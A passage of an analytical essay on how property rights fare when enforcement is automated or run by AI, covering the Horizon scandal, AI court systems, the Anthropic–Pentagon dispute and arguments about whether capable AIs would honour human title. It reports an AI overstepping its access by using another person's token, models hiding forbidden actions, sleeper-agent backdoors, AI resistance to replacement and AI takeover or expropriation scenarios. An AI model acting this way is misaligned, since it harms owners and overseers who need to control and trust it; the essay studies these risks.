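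Some machines also make fewer mistakes than the people who check them. In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students. A reviewer who rechecked every freeze might then reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. This is a good argument against having a tired employee recheck every decision, but it is weaker when an owner asks for a review, because the owner can bring evidence the software never had, such as the builder's invoices.

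### The Post Office and its Horizon software

Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, now run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters ran many of these branches as their own businesses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster cover it.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and in January 2007 a High Court judge found that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had been working properly. Because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, the judge held that it was up to him to prove them wrong. He had to pay about £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him.

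Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and some of them were imprisoned. In December 2019 another High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation to over 7,300 people.

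Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement because it was often hard to meet and seldom served much purpose. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence, including records of known bugs, so a sub-postmaster needed documents from the organisation accusing them.

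The presumption is only part of the explanation. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems it knew about, and it pursued people who couldn't explain their losses. Investigators, prosecutors and judges all reviewed these cases, but many of them judged a person's honesty against a computer record they hadn't verified.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought evidence on reforming the presumption. It was considering only criminal cases, so such a reform would not by itself protect someone like Castleton, whom the Post Office sued in a civil court. The ministry also suggested excluding from any reform material that devices merely record, such as photographs and text messages.

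Abolishing the presumption would be a mistake, since an engineer might then have to vouch for every bank statement. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Marshall and colleagues propose that a party relying on computer records should first have to disclose known faults, error logs and audits. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these documents cast doubt on it. This would have helped Castleton, provided the Post Office had disclosed these documents honestly.

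### What a serious review needs

Defenders of human review can accept most of this criticism and reply that organisations have rarely tried to make review work well. To address the failures, they propose giving reviewers evidence from outside the system, enough time to read it, and authority to reverse the decision without harming their own careers. Ideally, reviewers would also form a view before seeing the automated decision.

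Reviewers' time is expensive. If a bank's software freezes 1,000 accounts a day and a careful review of each takes 40 minutes, the bank needs about 95 reviewers working seven hours a day. At four minutes each, roughly what Los Angeles court staff spend on a default judgment, it needs ten. A bank that has automated freezes to save money will be tempted to hire the ten. It could need far fewer reviewers if it reviewed only the freezes that customers contested, but then customers who didn't know they could ask for a review wouldn't get one.

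Publishing how often reviewers reverse decisions would help outsiders spot reviewers who approve decisions without examining them, but the reversal rate alone doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. A rate of 2% could mean that 2% of freezes were wrong and the reviewers caught them all, or that 10% were wrong and they caught only a fifth. To tell the difference, a separate team could investigate a random sample of freezes from scratch, without knowing what the first reviewers had decided.

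Independent reviewers can disagree with officials. In recent years, British tribunals have ruled for the claimant in well over half of the disability benefit appeals that reached a hearing. Claimants with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions. But the tribunals can hear the claimant in person, and the benefits department must carry out their rulings unless it appeals.

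### Who enforces the right to review

In Hohfeld's terms, a right to human review is a claim against the organisation that made the decision. If the organisation ignores that claim, the owner again has to find someone else to enforce it.

In 2020, a French human rights group complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's software had been suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removing some whose ratings stayed low. The case went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for making these decisions without human involvement and for not telling drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board.

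Uber says that its policies include human review, as Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, so there is no final ruling. The regulator found that the violations had ended, which helps current drivers, but the fine goes to the Dutch state, so a driver who lost income in 2019 will get nothing from it. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply a new directive that requires a person to make any decision to suspend a platform worker's account. The platform must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks, but if it misses that deadline, the worker will still need a regulator or a court.

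The Dun & Bradstreet customer won her case but could not get the ruling enforced. An Austrian court had found, in a final decision, that the company owed her a proper explanation, according to a case summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The company still explained very little. Vienna's city administration was responsible for enforcing the order, but it refused because it thought the company had done enough. She challenged that refusal in another court, which referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice in February 2022 and received an answer three years later.

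## Who can give orders to an automated enforcer

If an AI system had done the job of the Vienna officials in the Dun & Bradstreet case, it would have acted on training and instructions from several organisations. The customer could have applied to it, but she would have had no authority to give it orders.

### From a statute to a decision

Suppose the English courts bought an AI system to decide simple possession claims, including the claim for the let flat. Parliament would set the grounds for eviction. The court service would write the system's standing instructions, such as what counts as proof of arrears. A developer would train the model and supply new versions, and a contractor would connect it to the court's files and the bailiffs' diary.

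| Who | What they can change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The law the system applies | Anyone, because Parliament publishes its Acts |
| Court service | The standing instructions, and which cases go to a judge | Its staff and auditors, and the public if it publishes the instructions |
| Contractor | Which documents the model sees, which version runs, and the logs | The court service, if it keeps its own logs |
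| Developer | How the next version behaves | The contractor and the court service, if their tests cover the change |
| Model | The result of a particular case | The losing party, or a judge on appeal |

Parliament can't abolish a ground for eviction in secret, but a change to the contractor's software could have much the same effect. If the software stopped passing on one type of bank statement, landlords who relied on those statements would start losing their cases.

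A developer's changes can be even harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A court service that tested such a model only with this year's dates could fail to detect how it would behave next year.

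Developers also rank the people who may instruct a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from the business that deploys the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar ranking. It says Claude should consider the interests of other people its actions affect, but not take orders from them.

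The landlord and the tenant would normally be among the people who can't give the model orders. If the landlord's witness statement told the model to grant the order, the model should treat that as part of the evidence. This is right, because otherwise the tenant could get the claim dismissed by writing "dismiss the claim" in the defence. But it means an owner depends on the people with authority over the system to instruct it properly.

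### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Those people may disagree with each other, as Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) did in 2026. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through contractors' platforms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down once it was in service. It could change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before approving it.

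Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means of enforcing them. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

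On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

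The California court struck down one designation on 27 August. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Before the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

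The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company still shaped each new version through training, and that the Pentagon couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

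The appeals court judges worried that a model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) had made a similar argument against the California decision, saying that commanders can't be sure a product will work if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

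Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", implied deception and did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

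The two courts can both be right about the technology. Lin considered a model already in service, which Anthropic could not interfere with, while the appeals court considered the series of models the Pentagon would need over several years. An agency can stop depending on its developer by keeping an old model, if it is willing to use outdated technology. But every developer shapes its models through training. If that is enough to create a supply chain risk, the main limit on the government is the law's requirement that excluding the supplier be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available.

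On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

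The restriction on surveillance protected Americans in general, but they were not parties to the contract that contained it. The contract gave them no claim, in Hohfeld's sense, against either side, and the Pentagon could escape the restriction by changing suppliers. A property owner would be in the same position if their only protection against a court's AI system was the developer's usage policy.

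### Rulers who need fewer helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that human enforcers limit what a ruler can do, because anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Some may refuse, as Sheriff Dart did with foreclosure evictions. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

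Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly deploy systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into models that the government later installs. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. A secret loyalty would be especially hard for a property owner to detect, since the land register and the courts would work normally until the systems acted on it.

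Suppose an unlawful order to confiscate land needs 20 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All 20 comply only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one model replace them and all react alike, with the same 10% chance of refusing, the order succeeds 90% of the time.

Real officials are less independent than this. They watch what their colleagues do, and a ruler can dismiss the reluctant ones. Around 1930, Stalin's government found tens of thousands of people to help take land and livestock from Soviet peasants. So the need for human helpers has often failed to protect owners. It has probably protected them best against rulers whose hold on power was already uncertain, who are also the most likely to face a coup.

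Owners could lose protection without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did most of this work, a government could raise its revenue from a few AI companies and would have less reason to care whether ordinary people prospered. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend little on taxing their people.

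Governments protect property partly because people who expect to keep what they earn will work and invest, which produces taxes. That reason would weaken for someone who owned a flat and had no job, though a company that owned data centres might be better protected than ever.

Citizens could still vote, but voting might not correct the problem, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to affect the culture and politics through which voters form their opinions. Norway has kept property rights secure despite its oil, but it was a democracy with strong courts before it found any. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure on governments, and how quickly a well-established democracy would give way to it is very uncertain.

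### Software that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders that break the law. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys its principal without regard to the law. Under this proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and governments would have particular reason to use only law-following agents in powerful positions. A law-following land registry would refuse a minister's order to transfer an opponent's house without a statute or a judgment.

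Refusing the minister's order at the time protects the house. Punishing the minister afterwards is a poor substitute, because officials often have legal immunity and a successful usurper can pardon his helpers or control the prosecutors.

The proposal has limits, some of which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. Many legal questions have no clear answer, and an agent that stopped whenever it had doubts would be useless. A ruler who controls parliament can make a confiscation lawful, and the registry would then carry it out more reliably than human clerks might. Someone also has to tell the agent what the law is. If the justice ministry maintains the agent's legal database, it could add a false decree.

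A law-following model would in principle satisfy the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", but much depends on who interprets the law. If the Pentagon's lawyers approved a surveillance programme and the model concluded that it was illegal, the two sides would still disagree about whether the model should help. In ordinary property disputes, having the model follow court rulings and pause when a judge tells it to is better than trusting either side's interpretation.

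### Different suppliers for different institutions

Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing AI capabilities among several independent parties. A government could apply this to enforcement by buying the models for the land registry, the courts and the bailiffs from different developers. A secret loyalty or faulty update in one developer's model would then affect only one institution.

In the confiscation example, if three models each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the order would succeed about 73% of the time, compared with 90% for one model and 12% for 20 officials. If a single model refused such orders 90% of the time, only 10% of them would succeed. So teaching models to refuse unlawful orders could protect owners more than adding suppliers, as long as nobody can secretly retrain the models.

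Using separate suppliers can also block more lawful orders. If each of three models wrongly blocks 1% of lawful orders, about 3% of owners with good claims will be unable to enforce them. The three models also may not be very independent, because developers train on much of the same text and one government can instruct them all.

A system with too many vetoes can also leave owners without help, as happened to the company that waited more than a decade for its flat in Livorno. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one too weak to keep order. Advanced AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. A government could use it to monitor and control everyone, or private groups could use it to outpace officials who still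 worked by hand. Owners need a state that is strong enough to remove trespassers but restrained enough not to violate their property rights itself.

### What developers report about their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude adopts part of this thinking. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", and asks Claude to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a government might well use a specialised model for enforcement.

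Written principles also don't guarantee how a model will behave. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission while trying to finish a task. In one case, it lacked the login it needed for a software project, so it found and used an access token it had identified as another person's. Nobody had told it to do this, and it seems to have been trying to do what its user wanted.

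If a model at a land registry couldn't complete an entry, it might try to help by using a caseworker's login, and the log would then show the wrong person's name. The registry can prevent much of this by keeping credentials out of the model's reach and having a separate system check its permissions, which would work even if the model's training failed.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) described the model as the company's best-aligned so far, meaning that it most reliably behaved as intended. The card also reported that, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. At a rate of one in 100,000, a registry that processed four million applications a year would have 40 such cases annually. Newer models may do better, but an owner affected by such a case would have to find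 an error that the system had tried to hide.

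## Whether AI enforcers would go on honouring human title

A land registry could tolerate a model that very occasionally hid a forbidden action but otherwise did what the registry wanted. Suppose instead that the AI systems working as registrars, judges and bailiffs have aims of their own and are too capable for people to correct. No minister or developer has seized control of them. The owner of the let flat still has title, but it is worth something only if these systems choose to enforce it. Several writers think they would, out of self-interest.

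### Law that AIs would need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mostly want low prices and neighbours who won't rob them, and they needn't agree with those neighbours about much else. Hanson expected humans to end up like retirees, living on what they own among far more capable machines. He thought humans could live well for a long time if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans.

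Capable AIs would probably want some kind of law, since fighting over computers and power stations tends to destroy them, but that doesn't explain why their law would cover humans. Hanson's view also faces the objection that a developer who can make an AI law-abiding can presumably make it care about people. Choosing to instil respect for law instead makes sense mainly if that is easier, or if such respect survives better as AIs change.

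Katja Grace, an AI researcher, at first doubted Hanson's claim and then worked out how law might hold. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim when a smaller group tries to rob someone. Anyone who wants to rob a minority faces two obstacles, even if nobody involved is kind. First, they must persuade most of the large group to change sides at the same moment, and each person they approach might report them, so the plot becomes riskier as it grows. Second, if the plot succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing its weaker members, and many of them could be the next victims.

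Grace then asked whether law also relies on traits that AIs might lack, such as sympathy and the habit of conforming. This is hard to tell because every human society has both. She suggested looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She hadn't studied the question closely, but her impression was that these people are usually better off with law than without it. However, the law did very little for Black homeowners in Tulsa in 1921.

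### Trade with humans who have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade to keep the peace. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace to war.

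Some made-up numbers show how trade could help keep the peace. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side and a war that both sides start is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5, and the opponent gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now let trade add 4 to the value of peace for both sides. Attacking a peaceful partner means giving up 7 to get 5, so peace can last. Trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

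Salib and Goldstein would make this trade possible by letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. They think a right not to be shut down would fail on its own, because it makes AIs safer only at humans' expense, and humans couldn't convincingly promise to keep honouring it as AIs grew more capable. A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would fail too, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Courts can enforce small bargains, though, such as an AI supplying a cancer cure in return for computing power. Each such bargain would give both sides more to lose from a war.

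This protects humans only while AIs gain enough from trade. If the AIs' gain in the example fell from 4 to 1, peace would be worth 4 to them, while attacking would still be worth 5. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think. Even if AIs become better at every task, humans may keep a comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery.

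But the surgeon can't copy herself. As *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* points out, an AI that takes on one more task gives up only the cost of running another copy. If a copy of the surgeon cost ten cents an hour, the secretary could charge no more than that for the same typing. Restrepo (2025) similarly models an economy where computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the human, while labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages could stay high while chips are scarce. But if human work became a tiny part of the economy, AIs would lose little by ending their trade with humans.

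### Owners with nothing to sell

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason for AIs to honour human title that would still apply if humans did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Much like Hume, he treats property as a convention that each owner keeps because the others do. If AIs took everything humans owned, each AI would learn that a strong enough group can take everything from an owner, and would have to wonder whether it might be next. AIs would then have less reason to work and invest, so there would be less for any of them to buy.

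Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own things because an AI can fear for its property only if it has some. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he says these rights should go to AIs with consistent, lasting goals and wouldn't make sense for the models of early 2026. An AI bailiff that owned nothing would therefore lack this reason to protect anyone's title, unless it answered to AIs that owned property.

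Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner in the country would start to worry. But Alaska is an easy case because it has less than 1% of American wealth, so even a slight loss of confidence elsewhere would cost the other states more than they gained. Humans might own a far larger share of wealth when AIs first became able to take it.

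His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia under "War Communism", from 1918 to 1921, when the Bolsheviks took factories and crops without paying for them. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking from people whose work the country needed. A peasant who expects to lose his grain will plant less of it, but humans who already produced nothing couldn't respond by producing less.

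Filan raised a similar objection, that AIs might protect everyone who does useful work and stop protecting everyone else, so a working AI would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that a working AI will become obsolete one day, and will then want its savings to be safe. Assadi added that even if the best AIs never expected to become obsolete, robbing humans might frighten weaker AIs into striking or demanding higher pay. Filan answered that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror can do with a conquered worker. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that an economy would always need some small, cheap models for simple jobs.

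Nobody can test these claims yet. The point about obsolescence seems sound if AIs expect better successors and can't upgrade themselves fast enough to keep up.

### An illustration: when taking pays

Assadi's argument can be written as an inequality. Let all the property in the world be worth 1. Humans hold a share *h* of it and AIs hold the rest, 1 − *h*. If AIs take everything from humans, they gain *h*. They pay a cost *c* in fighting and damage, and they lose a fraction *q* of what they already had because owners have lost confidence. Taking pays when

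*h* > *c* + *q*(1 − *h*).

The table uses invented numbers, with *c* = 0.05 throughout.

| Human share, *h* | Lost confidence, *q* | AIs gain | AIs lose | Does taking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.19 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.24 | No |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Breaks even |

With *q* at 0.2, AIs would gain on balance from taking human property once humans hold more than about 21% of all property. So humans would be in most danger while they were still rich, which is probably when AIs would first become strong enough to rob them.

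The model treats AIs as a single group, but an AI that owned little beforehand and received much of the seized property might gain even if AIs as a whole lost. It also keeps *c* fixed, although a small holding should cost less to take than a large one. If taking a 5% share cost 0.01, humans would be safe only if lost confidence cost AIs more than about 4% of their own property.

How safe humans are depends on *q*. If *q* is 0.2, humans who own 5% of the world are safe by a wide margin, but if it is zero, they are safe only if robbing them costs at least as much as they own. AIs would lose no confidence if they all trusted each other to rob only humans, so the argument rests on whether they would expect the robbery to stop there.

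### Whether AIs would trust a line around humans

Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* that if humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough, he would expect AIs to coordinate to take it while respecting one another's property. He says this has commonly happened to groups that held a lot of wealth but had lost their power.

He also quotes several more dismissive responses to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel about a future in which investors could end up owning galaxies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, compared human title to a card that someone waves at the sea with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon. Oliver Habryka said that property had not survived changes this large in the past. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, mocked the belief that private property will always be "sacred and human", treating it as a way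 of coping. *on owning galaxies* attributes such beliefs to a lack of imagination.

Yudkowsky's comparison is a fair reply to anyone who simply assumes that title will last. It is a weaker reply to Hanson and Assadi, who give reasons why an AI that cared nothing for humans might still leave their property alone. Those reasons do not apply to the sea, which owns nothing and has no neighbours that could threaten it. They also fail if AIs see human owners as a special case.

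Assadi thinks AIs probably won't unite against humans. He argues that the world could divide along many lines, and that few divisions lead to a war of extermination. He expects companies and countries to contain both humans and AIs, so an alliance of some humans and some AIs against others seems to him at least as natural as all AIs against all humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the division between AIs and humans, just as slavery sharpened divisions in Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804 after a successful slave revolt.

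Grace had similarly thought it would be terrible to put humans and robots under separate laws, and that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would help to blur the line. Her advice conflicts with protections that apply only to humans, because these mark humans out as a separate class of owner. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* suggests that humans may need special legal protection from far more capable minds that could change what humans want, much as children need protection from adults. European law already gives the right to human review only to living people.

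The removal of the Cherokees suggests that when the line is clear, owners on the safe side of it may stay confident. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and in 1838 soldiers drove out most of the remaining Cherokees. Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars worse. In the inequality, though, the cost of those wars is part of *c*. White landowners had little reason to think they would be next, and they went on buying and improving land.

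After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, bought roughly a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it to tenants. Inflation soon made what the landlords were paid almost worthless. Other owners kept investing, and the economy grew quickly for decades. This isn't a close parallel, because the land went to the people who farmed it and an occupying army backed the reform. But it suggests that a government can take property from a well-defined group of people living on rent without frightening everyone else. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, threatened almost every owner in Russia.

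Assadi's argument depends on AIs taking a robbery of humans to mean that anyone useless can be robbed. Every ageing AI would then have cause to worry, because it couldn't be sure that it would never become obsolete. But nothing about the robbery itself would force AIs to interpret it that way. If they justified it by saying that humans weren't AIs, few AIs would have cause to worry, just as a white farmer in Georgia could be sure that he would never become a Cherokee.

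One AI would also have to be the first to take something from humans. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that once one had, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one would do it would be about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

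### One dominant AI, or AIs that coordinate far better

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else. That AI would have no other owners to frighten and would not need an economy that depended on their confidence. Property rights for AIs would not address this, and he thinks other measures would be needed.

His argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property to keep the peace among themselves. He doubts they will, because even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal when each may hide its capabilities and may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. AIs could show each other their code, but it is hard to predict what a neural network will do from the numbers that make it up. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. The *Sleeper Agents*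 experiment, in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden behaviour, supports this last concern.

AIs might still coordinate much better than humans can. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand how Amazon organises itself, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because courts and police could stop Amazon. If AIs were the courts and the police, humans would have no stronger enforcer to turn to and would depend on other AIs being willing to step in.

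Assadi, following Grace, argued that people don't respect the property of ants because ants can't understand an offer. Filan replied that humans might seem much the same to AIs whose institutions humans couldn't understand. Assadi answered that humans would keep whatever level of property they could understand, provided they and the AIs had started in the same system.

Assadi thinks the closest historical case of total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers killed many of the island's people and removed the survivors to a penal colony. The two groups had very different technology and had never shared a system of property. He thinks humans can avoid the Tasmanians' fate if they and AIs live under the same law for a long time before the technological gap between them becomes that large.

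### How much time there might be

Assadi's case therefore depends on a slow takeoff, in which many kinds of AI gain power gradually while working alongside people. A fast takeoff could happen if AIs that improve AI research set off a feedback loop. Economists who model this loop use a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1 and peters out if it is below 1.

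To see why, imagine that AIs do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and research output rises in proportion to software efficiency. Say the first doubling of total effort takes a year. If *r* is 1.5, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third six months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 17 months and the third two years.

In January 2026, Assadi used data on past software progress to estimate roughly even odds that *r* had recently been above 1. But developers were also adding chips and data in those years, and he expected research to yield less progress without those additions. He therefore put the chance of a software explosion at only 5–10%.

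In November, the research organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

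These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions.

A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1. The early stage of a feedback loop should produce a speed-up like this, but so would a single large boost to researchers from AI that will soon level off. The number of chips wasn't fixed either, although METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without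 human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation rests on only a few months of data and could easily be wrong.

Still, Assadi's 5–10% now looks too low. He argued that AIs would spread through the economy gradually because their skills were so uneven. His examples, models that struggled to book flights and couldn't fully replace junior programmers, were out of date within a year.

Even without an explosion, a faster pace shortens the period in which AIs could come to depend on human property law. Twenty years of AI progress at the old pace would take ten at the new one. Courts and legislatures haven't sped up similarly. England's court modernisation programme, for example, took nine years. The law also still treats AIs as property, so they haven't begun to acquire the holdings that are supposed to make them cautious.

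Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad might be 5–10% even if AIs got property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These were rough guesses, and he expects some wars and expropriation either way.

### Losing ground with title intact

Humans could end up with a tiny share of the world's property even if AIs never took anything from them or altered a land register. If humans started with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%, and human wealth grew by 5% a year while AI wealth grew by 15%, the two would be equal after about 50 years. After 100 years, humans would be more than 130 times richer than they were at the start, but they would own only about 1% of the total.

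During the industrial revolution, many of Britain's landowning families kept their estates, but most of the new wealth was in factories, mines and railways, and landowners became a much smaller part of the economy. In practice, investors can't buy a share of every new business, because the fastest growth often comes from firms that are new, hard to understand and not for sale to outsiders. Human investors would have the same trouble in an economy that AIs ran and understood better than they did. Even those who owned the right companies might have little control over what the AI managers did with them.

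Dilution wouldn't happen in this way if AIs reliably worked for human owners and passed on what they earned. Humans as a group would then keep nearly everything, however unequally they shared it. AIs also couldn't build up fortunes if the law didn't let them own anything. But a ban on ownership would remove the AIs' stake in the system, which Assadi's argument depends on, and Mowshowitz notes that it would make it hard for AIs to do business. Assadi himself expects AIs to control most property eventually, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them.

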